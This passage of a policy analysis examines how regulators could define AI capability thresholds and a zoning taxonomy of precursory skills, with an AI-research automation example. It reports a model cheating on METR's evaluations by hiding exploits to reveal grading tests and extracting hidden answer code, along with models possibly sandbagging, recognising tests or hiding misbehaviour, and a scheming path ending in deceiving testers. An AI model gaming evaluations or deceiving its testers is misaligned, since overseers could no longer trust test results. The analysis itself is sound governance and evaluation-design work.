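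A few developers have put numbers on some parts of a threshold. Magic, an AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million for compute, has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies the actor, the time and the money but not the success rate. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds* could not establish why.

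The elicitation budget alone can change the result. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of shorter hacking tasks on which the AI Security Institute normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. But an unlimited budget would make the definition impossible to apply, because testers could never say they had tried hard enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing a test of maximum capability on a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model's weights but has little computing power for further training.

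Amazon's study shows why a capability rule should require testing with safeguards off. An unreleased model exceeded the threshold for radiological threats. The company then trained it on examples of the problem and updated its content filter, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold. If a reporting rule covered only the protected version, officials would never learn of the first result.

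### How scoring changes the answer

The scoring rule matters when a model cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

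METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If a report were due when a model's time horizon passed 60 hours, the developer would not have to report under METR's usual method but would under either of the other two, even though the model and its answers are the same in all three cases. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which explains why the upper limit was more than five years of full-time work.

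METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for general software work, because a programmer who steals the answer has not written the program. It makes less sense for a threshold on hacking, because a model that gets an exploit past its examiner has shown a skill the threshold covers, even though it has not done the assigned task. This is a good reason to require disclosure of such attempts even where they count as failures.

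METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Which outcome, and compared with what?

Trials with people raise similar problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

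The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). If a threshold required the completion rate to be higher with AI than without, the models available at the time would not have crossed it.

Other outcomes in the same trial, however, favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the gap was significant. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical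 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So whether the model significantly helps could depend on which task the rule singles out and how it treats people who drop out. A developer that chose the outcome after seeing the data could probably find one that supported the conclusion it wanted.

The trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

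The baseline in the trial was the internet without AI, so the researchers had to block even the AI-written summaries that search engines now display. That baseline is sensible for measuring the total effect of AI, but few real attackers in 2026 would work under those conditions. If the comparison group had used an older AI model, the trial would instead have measured what the newer model added. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still called the choice of baseline an open question for the industry. The forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also leaves it open, comparing a model with "other available resources".

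Amazon's study shows that a developer can set the criteria for a threshold in advance. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write attack plans for imaginary scenarios, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The model's help counted as "material uplift" only if it raised grades by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. It had to meet both conditions in each of two groups: people who planned with the model from the start and people who used it to improve an existing plan.

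The model met this criterion only for radiological threats, but it gave expert-level instruction often enough to meet another of the study's criteria in all four domains. A duty to report "expert-level instruction" would have produced four reports, while a duty to report "material uplift" would have produced only one.

Even this framework has gaps. Gupta and colleagues let the material-uplift criterion decide the overall result in one place, but require the model to meet every capability criterion in another. Both rules produced the same result in their study but might not in the next one. The 10% margin also works poorly when success is rare. If beginners succeed 6.6% of the time at baseline, as in the biology trial, a model could raise the rate to 16%, more than double, and still fall short of a ten-point increase. For severe harms, a drafter might do better to specify a ratio, or to accept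 either a ratio or a fixed increase.

### How many attempts are enough?

A model's performance varies between attempts, so a test result only estimates its underlying success rate. For example, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested completed the whole attack on the 32-step network in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in six of ten.

Suppose a report is due at a success rate of 50%. The standard exact method (known as Clopper–Pearson) gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with each result. For three successes in ten, the lower end is the rate *p* at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

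P(3 or more successes in 10 attempts | *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.07.

The upper end is about 0.65, the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The rule could compare the threshold with the point estimate, the lower end or the upper end of the interval.

| Result | Point estimate | Exact 95% interval | Due if the estimate is at least 50%? | Due if the lower bound is at least 50%? | Due if the upper bound is at least 50%? |
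|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | No | No | Yes |
| Later checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% | Yes | No | Yes |

The same two results can therefore lead to no reports, one report or two. With only ten attempts, the point estimate often puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score below 50%, and so go unreported, about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of 30% would score at least 50%, and so be reported, about 15% of the time.

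A rule based on the lower bound requires strong proof of the capability. With ten attempts, the model would have to succeed nine times. With five attempts, even a perfect score would not be enough, because the lower bound would be 48%. A developer could therefore avoid reporting by running fewer attempts.

Using the upper bound reverses this incentive. A report is due unless the test shows that the rate is probably below 50%, which requires at least nine failures in ten attempts. A developer that ran only five attempts would have to report even if all five failed, so a developer confident that its model is weak has a reason to test it more. The upper bound also produces more false alarms. That seems acceptable if the report is short and confidential, but less so if it automatically delays a release. A regulator could reasonably use the upper bound to decide who sends a report and the lower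 bound to decide who faces restrictions.

The AI Security Institute says GPT-5.5 completed the network in three of ten attempts, while Anterola and colleagues say two of ten. On either figure, a report would be due only under the upper-bound rule.

More attempts narrow the interval slowly. Sixty successes in a hundred attempts would give a lower bound of 49.7%, still just short of the threshold. Showing that a model almost never succeeds also takes many attempts. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of 28 failures in a row would be 0.9^28, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A tester therefore needs 29 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more. Ten straight failures rule out only rates above about 26%.

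These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a missing tool or an obstacle early in the task, 29 failures may provide little more evidence than one. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview never completed the institute's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so its failures were little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. The later checkpoint completed the network in three of ten attempts. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the networks, prompts and tools, and by starting some attempts partway through the attack.

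A success rate per attempt can also mislead if attackers can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. An early failure against a real company might alert the defenders and end the attack, but when the targets are thousands of small companies with nobody watching, a failure might cost only the price of the tokens. The definition should therefore fix the number of tries as well as the success rate. A threshold of 50% on a single try may be far too high for attacks that are cheap to repeat.

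### What different triggers measure

A complete operational definition is expensive to apply. Drafters have simpler options, but each measures something different.

| Trigger | What it measures | Earliest use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of the effort to build the model | Before training | Misses efficient models and later improvements |
| Benchmark score | Performance on fixed problems | First usable checkpoint | Tests skills in isolation and becomes too easy |
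| Task-based test | Whether the model can do a realistic job | First usable checkpoint | Depends on elicitation and on how realistic the simulation is |
| Uplift trial | How much better people do with the model | Once people can use it, with results weeks or months later | Slow, expensive and often too small |
| Expert judgement | An overall view of the evidence | Any time | Hard to check or compare |

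Training compute is the easiest measure to defend on practical grounds. Developers know it in advance, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that it is easy to calculate and that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. It also roughly tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. But its link to danger is indirect and imperfect. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting its training data, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk.

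The first two of these links have weakened. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although such work usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier-level model under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model the developer already has, or using more compute when the model runs. The last needs no extra training, and none of the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares covers it. This gap matters because, in the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview kept getting further through the simulated network as its token budget rose to 100 million.

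The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* says that thresholds tied more directly to capability would be preferable, but that compute is a useful proxy until they mature.

Benchmarks come closer to measuring capability, and they are quick to run and easy to compare. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a specific skill, while a real attack requires a model to chain dozens of steps. High scores can also overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The models in the biology trial had done well on biology benchmarks, yet participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

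An uplift trial measures what most biological thresholds describe, but it is too slow to be the only trigger for a report before release. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and during that time OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, which the researchers then gave to participants. Amazon had to invite more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. Uplift trials are better for checking whether a faster test predicts how much a model actually helps people, so that developers can rely on that test for later models.

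Expert judgement can use evidence that no single test captures. After getting three incompatible time horizons, METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was reasonable, but another group could weigh the same evidence differently. Experts also misjudge what beginners can do. Before the biology trial, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

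*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes a more formal way to combine evidence using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as new evidence arrives. A network might connect a model's skill at writing exploits to the number of attackers who would use the model, and then to the expected damage. This would avoid treating a model just below a cut-off as safe and one just above it as dangerous. However, many of the probabilities would have to come from expert opinion, so two developers could enter different values in the same network. For now, the method looks more useful for setting a threshold than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it.

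### A cheap screen before a costly test

Drafters do not have to choose a single trigger. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests afterwards. Their principle is that a crude measure should carry only light duties, while costlier duties should depend on a better measure. For reporting, the process would have three steps:

1. The regulator publishes a simple screen that any developer can apply to its own model.
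2. If the model meets the screen, the developer must run the full capability test or let an outside tester do so.
3. The result of the test determines whether a report on the capability is due.

The screen takes a few minutes with a calculator, whereas ten attempts at the simulated network could use a billion tokens. The 29 attempts needed to rule out a 10% success rate could use nearly three billion. Requiring such testing from every company that adapts a small model for customer service would be wasteful.

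Other regulators work in a similar way. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has crossed a set level before requiring a full ecological risk assessment. In the EU, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic risks they create. A large number of users is a reason to examine a platform, though it does not prove that the platform is harmful.

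Export controls are a useful precedent for governments that want to keep their tests secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) explains that US export controls have long used published thresholds, such as encryption key length and computing hardware performance. Companies can therefore work out their obligations even though the government's assessment methods are classified. De Mooy proposes the same arrangement for AI, with a public screening threshold based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. Developers could apply the public threshold themselves, which they cannot do with the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409.

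The encryption precedent suits a compute screen better than a capability screen. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, just as a developer chooses how much compute to use, so both can know before they build anything whether they will cross a threshold. Developers don't choose in advance exactly how well a model will hack, so a public capability screen would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of an unfinished model.

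De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model goes untested and nobody learns of the mistake, while flagging a harmless model only means the developer pays for an unnecessary test. The screen should therefore be set lower than the level that worries regulators. Suppose they are concerned about models that perform as well as a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If later improvements can improve performance as much as using 20 times more compute, a model trained with 10^26 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP might reach that level, so the screen would have to be about that low.

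A low compute screen still misses some efficient models, and it covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would instead base coverage on the company, for example on its annual spending on AI research or compute. They expect five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. A large developer would then have to test its important new models however little compute each one took, and could not avoid testing by keeping one run just under a limit. However, a small company with an unusually capable model would not be covered. Covering a model if either its own compute or its developer's spending is high enough would leave fewer gaps than using one test alone.

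### When the test misleads

Even a precise test can give the wrong result, most often, probably, because the testers did not draw out the model's full capability. A definition can require a minimum effort to do so, including use of the best tools the developer uses itself, and independent testers can look for methods the developer missed. A negative result should still come with a description of what the testers tried, and it applies only to the version they tested. The AI Security Institute notes that Mythos Preview's results improved markedly between checkpoints, without the release of a new model.

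A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Testers can make tests more realistic, look for unexplained drops in performance, and read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. METR could read this reasoning and was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more worrying tendencies. It would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide them. METR believes that a traditional test before deployment cannot settle the matter without deep access to the company's internal systems. A reporting rule that relies on low scores therefore needs some evidence that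 the model was trying to do well.

Saturation, where models score so highly that a test no longer separates them, is less serious for a threshold than for a ranking. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest short-format tasks every time, even with the token limit. Those tasks can no longer show how much further the model's abilities extend, but they would clearly show that it had passed a reporting threshold of 50%. Saturation becomes a problem when a regulator wants a higher threshold and has no harder test, which is why the institute is building simulations with active defences. Regulators would have to run old and new tests side by side for a while to tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the tests.

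Developers can also game a precise rule. They might train on the test problems, stop testing when the results look good, or run several batches and submit the lowest score. Keeping the problems secret makes it harder to train on them, although developers then have to trust that the problems are fair. To address the other two tactics, a rule can fix the number of attempts beforehand and require developers to disclose every run. Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting data for a similar reason.

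The best argument for keeping a broad standard alongside the exact test is that no list of precautions will anticipate every trick. A developer would have to report any model that crossed the threshold or that it had other strong reasons to believe could do equivalent harm. If the exploit writer failed the network test but found unknown flaws in widely used server software during ordinary work, its developer could not use the failed test as a reason not to report it. The broad clause would still be open to interpretation, but a regulator could compare the disputed capability with a defined one.

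## How can a taxonomy give earlier warning than a single threshold?

Even a precise capability threshold gives only one warning, when a model crosses it. If regulators set the threshold at the point where a model could do great harm, the warning comes late. Setting it much lower gives an earlier warning, but officials then can't tell a model that has only just crossed it from one that is close to being dangerous. A taxonomy of capabilities would give them a series of warnings by listing the simpler skills that lead up to a dangerous capability, ordered by how close they are to it. Pistillo and Stix proposed such a "zoning taxonomy" in 2024, alongside their survey of reporting rules.

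### Precursory capabilities

A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a given high-impact capability requires. Pistillo and Stix call these "but for" skills, borrowing a phrase lawyers use for causes, as in "but for the driver's speeding, the crash would not have happened." In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to open locks, which takes technical knowledge, precision and skill with tools. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

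If skill A is a precursory capability of a dangerous capability H, a model cannot have H without A. A model that has A may still lack H, so finding A shows only that the model meets one requirement for H.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that developers' frameworks already rely on an implicit "inability argument", which is that a model is safe because it cannot do what the thresholds describe. A test for a precursory capability can support this argument with little effort. For example, a model that cannot run an experiment cannot automate research.

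Pistillo and Stix took the idea from event-tree analysis, which engineers use to describe possible accidents at nuclear power stations. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Each path ends in an outcome, from a safe shutdown to a melted core, so engineers can see how many more safeguards would have to fail before an accident. They can also multiply the probabilities along a path to estimate how likely that path is.

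Pistillo and Stix borrowed the sequence of steps but not the arithmetic. American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody has reliable probabilities of this kind for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which draws on discussions at the AI Action Summit, cautions against comparisons with nuclear power and aviation.

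### From skills to zones

A zone is a group of precursor capabilities that are about equally far from a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Suppose the red line is the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. The zones leading up to it might be, in order, explaining a known flaw in a piece of code, reproducing a published exploit, finding an unknown flaw, and writing a working exploit for hardened server software. With a single threshold at the red line, officials would first hear about a model when it could already break in. If zones were used, officials could get their first report when a model reproduced a published exploit, and later reports would show which obstacles remained.

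Pistillo and Stix use the taxonomy to fill in all five parts of a reporting rule. The trigger is the first detection of a listed skill in the developer's own tests, and the content is information about that skill. The report is due as soon as the developer knows, before deployment. It goes to an AI safety institute, which protects it more strictly the closer the skill is to the red line, and classifies it if necessary. For example, a developer that found its model could reproduce published exploits would know it had to report this, and the institute would use the skill's zone to decide how carefully to store the report.

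Pistillo and Stix do not specify the tests, the number of zones for each danger, or how much technical detail a report should contain. Their zones also measure distance in steps rather than time, so they don't show whether the last step would take two weeks or two years.

The proposal's one worked illustration concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. It starts with a model that can reason about itself and achieve goals, moves to one that can reason about human oversight, and ends with one that can deceive its testers undetected. The proposal calls this an example, not a complete description, and recommends that a fuller version show the skills as a network. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the proposal, repeats that the illustration is not comprehensive.

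### How zones differ from other scales

Developers were already breaking some dangerous capabilities into parts. Anthropic had listed simpler tasks on the way to its threshold for autonomous AI. The tasks included self-copying, exploiting security flaws and deceiving people. OpenAI had a similar list, and Google DeepMind named two components, a model's ability to acquire resources and its ability to keep more copies of itself running. Pistillo and Stix want to extend this practice to all the precursors they can identify and have every developer use the same list.

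They also distinguish precursory capabilities from the capability levels in company frameworks. A level describes how much of an ability a model has, while a precursory capability is one component of that ability. For example, OpenAI could rate two models High for cyber capabilities even if one lacks a single skill needed for Critical and the other lacks four.

Pistillo later proposed that companies replace their capability thresholds with a shared list of precursory capabilities and use it for safeguards as well as reports. If a model plausibly had a listed capability and the company could not show that the model was safe, the company would have to take containment measures it had committed to in advance.

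The zoning taxonomy also builds on the early-warning thresholds that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Venice in 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Gardels reprints their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability at which a model may cross, or come close to crossing, a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm, and states could require independent experts to approve the case before further training or deployment. The scientists wanted the threshold to determine how much scrutiny a model gets, whereas Pistillo and Stix mainly want to determine what information is shared and when. A government could use both by basing reports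 on the zones and requiring a safety case once a model crosses a particular zone boundary.

Other taxonomies order different things. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy classifies tests, so a red-team exercise on a harmless skill belongs in the same category as one on a lethal skill. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, rates general abilities. Its scale for language runs from rudimentary to sophisticated and takes account of reasoning, learning and the number of languages a system handles. The scale does not lead to a red line, because a model that learns twenty more languages moves up it without necessarily getting closer to causing harm.

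### An example: the automation of AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up the development of more capable systems and make them harder for people to understand or control. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that leading AI companies increasingly depend on such systems and that some observers expect full automation of AI research to follow.

The zones in the table are invented, and no company or regulator uses them. The red line is a system that can run the whole cycle of research without people. Each earlier skill is plausibly necessary for this. For example, a system must be able to check an experiment to determine whether its successor is better.

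| Zone | Skill | Test | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs and checks an existing experiment | Reproduces the results of at least half of a set of published papers, given their code and data | A line in the model's public documentation | The public |
| 2 | Solves a defined problem | Completes at least half of a set of unpublished tasks that take a skilled researcher three days; testers record every human intervention | Scores, tools and number of interventions | AI safety institute |
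| 3 | Turns a broad goal into a finished project | Completes at least half of a set of month-long projects from one-paragraph goals; a person may stop the system but not advise it | Scores, the share of the company's own research done this way, and how people supervise it | Institute staff with security clearance |
| 4 | Chooses worthwhile projects | Plans research within a fixed computing budget; experts who don't know who made the plans rate them at least as highly as those of the company's researchers | Full methods and results, planned safeguards, and a forecast for the red line | Cleared institute staff and a national security agency |
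| Red line | Runs the whole cycle | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys an improved model inside a sealed environment, without human help | Immediate notice, with evidence that safeguards work | Cleared institute staff, the security agency and the responsible minister |

The leading models have probably passed Zone 1. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls reproducing existing research a prerequisite for original research. It cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must replicate a paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

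The nearest public measure for Zone 2 is OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so whether the intern passes the Zone 2 test depends on how many interventions the test allows. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

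Anthropic has published a measure closer to Zone 3. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

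These figures come from the companies themselves and do not measure capability directly. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records to describe how much of the company's work Claude does and how independently. Claude's share could rise because Claude had improved, because staff had come to trust it more, or because they had more routine work that month. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

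Neither company claims to have reached Zone 4. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share is weak evidence, though, because deciding what to research next takes far fewer words than writing the code that follows.

If these measures are roughly right, a government with this taxonomy would by now have received reports on Zone 1, probably Zone 2, and possibly Zone 3, while one with a single threshold at full automation would have received none. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

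A rival approach, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defines levels by how much a system speeds up the labour in AI research, rather than by a list of skills. A "3x AI" speeds it up threefold. This measures what governments probably care about most, whichever skills produce it. But a developer can observe the speed-up only after it has started using the system, and even then the speed-up is hard to estimate. METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic in a report dated 5 November 2026. According to Globaia, the result was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

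Those redactions fit the principle that secrecy should increase near a red line, but OpenAI thinks companies should have to track their progress towards self-improving AI in public. Companies could do both by publishing totals, such as the share of work at each level, and sending the methods only to cleared officials. The public would still have to trust those officials to check the totals.

### Several routes to one harm

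The idea of a "but for" skill fails if there is more than one way to cause the harm. In Pistillo and Stix's example, locksmithing is not strictly necessary, because a thief who cannot pick locks might use explosives or steal the key. Similarly, a model that cannot write an exploit might break into a company's network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

AI research has this problem too. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, essentially all participants predicted that automating engineering alone would substantially accelerate research. If they are right, a large acceleration doesn't require every zone in the table, though full automation does. A system could then pose much of the danger without ever learning to choose worthwhile projects, and a warning at Zone 4 would come too late.

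One solution is to describe skills by what they achieve. Gaining access to the network, for example, is necessary for any break-in, whether the model uses an exploit or a stolen password. But broader descriptions are harder to test, because testers have to try every route they can think of.

Another is to replace the single line of zones with a network, as Pistillo and Stix suggest for their scheming example. Each route to the harm is then a set of skills, and a model's distance from the red line is the smallest number of skills it lacks on any route:

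distance = the minimum, over all known routes, of the number of skills on the route that the model lacks

One route to a break-in might require finding a flaw, writing an exploit and moving through the network, while another requires writing a convincing email, stealing a password and moving through the network. A model that can find flaws, write the email and steal the password lacks two skills on the first route and only one on the second. Its distance is therefore one, even though it cannot write an exploit. The calculation treats all missing skills as equally hard to acquire and covers only the routes that somebody has thought of, so a low number is stronger evidence that a model is close to enabling a break-in than a high number is that it is far from doing so.

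### Common precursors and uneven progress

The earliest precursors are so general that almost every model has them. Pistillo and Stix's example begins with the abilities to reason about oneself and to achieve goals, which an ordinary chatbot arguably has. If developers reported each of these on discovery, institutes would receive reports on nearly every model and learn almost nothing from them.

A precursor is a stronger warning sign when it is rarer among models that won't reach the red line. Suppose officials think a new model has a 10% chance of reaching a red line within a year, and every model that will reach it already has a certain precursor. If 90% of the other models also have the precursor, finding it in the new model raises the probability only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%. If only 20% of the others have it, the probability rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about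 36%.

Reports should therefore start at the zone where the leading models still differ. They no longer differ in Zone 1 of the research example, so that zone requires only a line in public documentation. Common precursors are still useful for clearing weak models, since a model that lacks one needs no further tests for the related danger.

Abilities may also develop out of the expected order. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and found that use grew in all six between January and August 2026. Growing use does not prove growing ability, but nothing in these results suggests that agents master one stage before starting the next.

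If one skill is necessary for another, a model cannot have the second without the first, but it might acquire both in the same training run. A developer should therefore test for every zone each time and report the highest one the model reaches, instead of waiting for a model to pass the zones in turn. If a model passes the Zone 3 test but fails the Zone 2 test, either the Zone 2 test failed to detect a skill the model has, or that skill isn't necessary for Zone 3. The second would be a reason to redraw the taxonomy.

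### Borrowed skills and short warnings

A model can make up for a missing skill with a software tool or help from other models. Companies already work this way. In August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

Developers can partly solve this by testing whole systems, with the best tools and groups of agents they use themselves, and retesting when those change. A skill then counts as present if any part of the system supplies it. But developers cannot test combinations that outsiders will invent after release. If a model lacks only skills that it could easily get from other tools or agents, officials should therefore treat it as closer to the red line than its own abilities suggest.

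Another problem is that several warnings may arrive almost together if progress is fast. Anthropic's AL4 share rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. If it followed an S-shaped curve at the same pace, it would pass 50% less than two months after August and 90% less than six months after. If a company summarised its internal use every three months, as California's SB 53 normally requires for assessments of catastrophic risk, the share could rise from a quarter to more than half between two summaries. The rise may well slow, because the work that is hardest to automate comes last. OpenAI expects such tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

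Under a taxonomy, two reports on different zones show officials how fast capabilities are advancing, which a single report cannot do. Officials can then ask for more frequent reports or prepare early for the next zone. If a model goes through all the zones in one training run, the taxonomy gives no more warning than a single threshold would.

Pistillo also considers a practical objection, that researchers may not understand capabilities well enough to agree on a taxonomy, and that by the time they did, it would be out of date. Developers might do better to agree on what an existing phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance" means. Pistillo replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on and add others later. This is reasonable, but it still takes considerable work, because every zone needs its own task, pass mark and rules for testers. A regulator with limited staff could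 specify only the next two zones that leading models have yet to reach, and leave the rest in outline.

### Has anyone adopted a zoning taxonomy?

No government, company or standards body appears to have adopted such a taxonomy. Pistillo and Stix had hoped the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments would start using theirs before the Paris summit in February 2025. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* claims that its work on dangerous capability evaluations, including the taxonomy, has informed legislation on both sides of the Atlantic, but it does not name a law or agency that uses the taxonomy's zones.

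Apollo Research has since produced related work. Its *Technical AI Governance* page lists a November 2025 "playbook" that distinguishes degrees of loss of control over AI, and a June 2026 threat map that traces pathways from the use of AI in AI research to loss of control. Unlike a single line of zones, a map of pathways can show several routes to the same harm.

Others are still trying to agree on the red lines. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, proposes merging the major developers' thresholds into a minimum that they all support, and building a public website to track how close models are to it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks about how governments might set measurable and enforceable red lines. There is more agreement on which dangers matter. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency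 Preparedness in China* finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds closely parallel the catastrophic risks in a Chinese governance framework. But it is much easier to agree that cyberattacks are dangerous than to agree on the skills that lead up to them.

Pistillo suggests that developers first reach a rough consensus through the Frontier Model Forum, and that a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then refine it. An ISO standard usually takes about three years. The success rate on CORE-Bench rose from 20% to saturation in less than half that time, so a formal standard for Zone 1 would have been obsolete before it was published. The standard could list the skills while a faster body, such as the Frontier Model Forum or an AI safety institute, updated the tests.

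The research group Epoch AI has produced the closest thing to a shared taxonomy in this field. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Epoch AI calls a first attempt, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Two competing companies have already adopted parts of it voluntarily. OpenAI has used the six categories to classify its agents' work, and Anthropic based its index on the automation scale.

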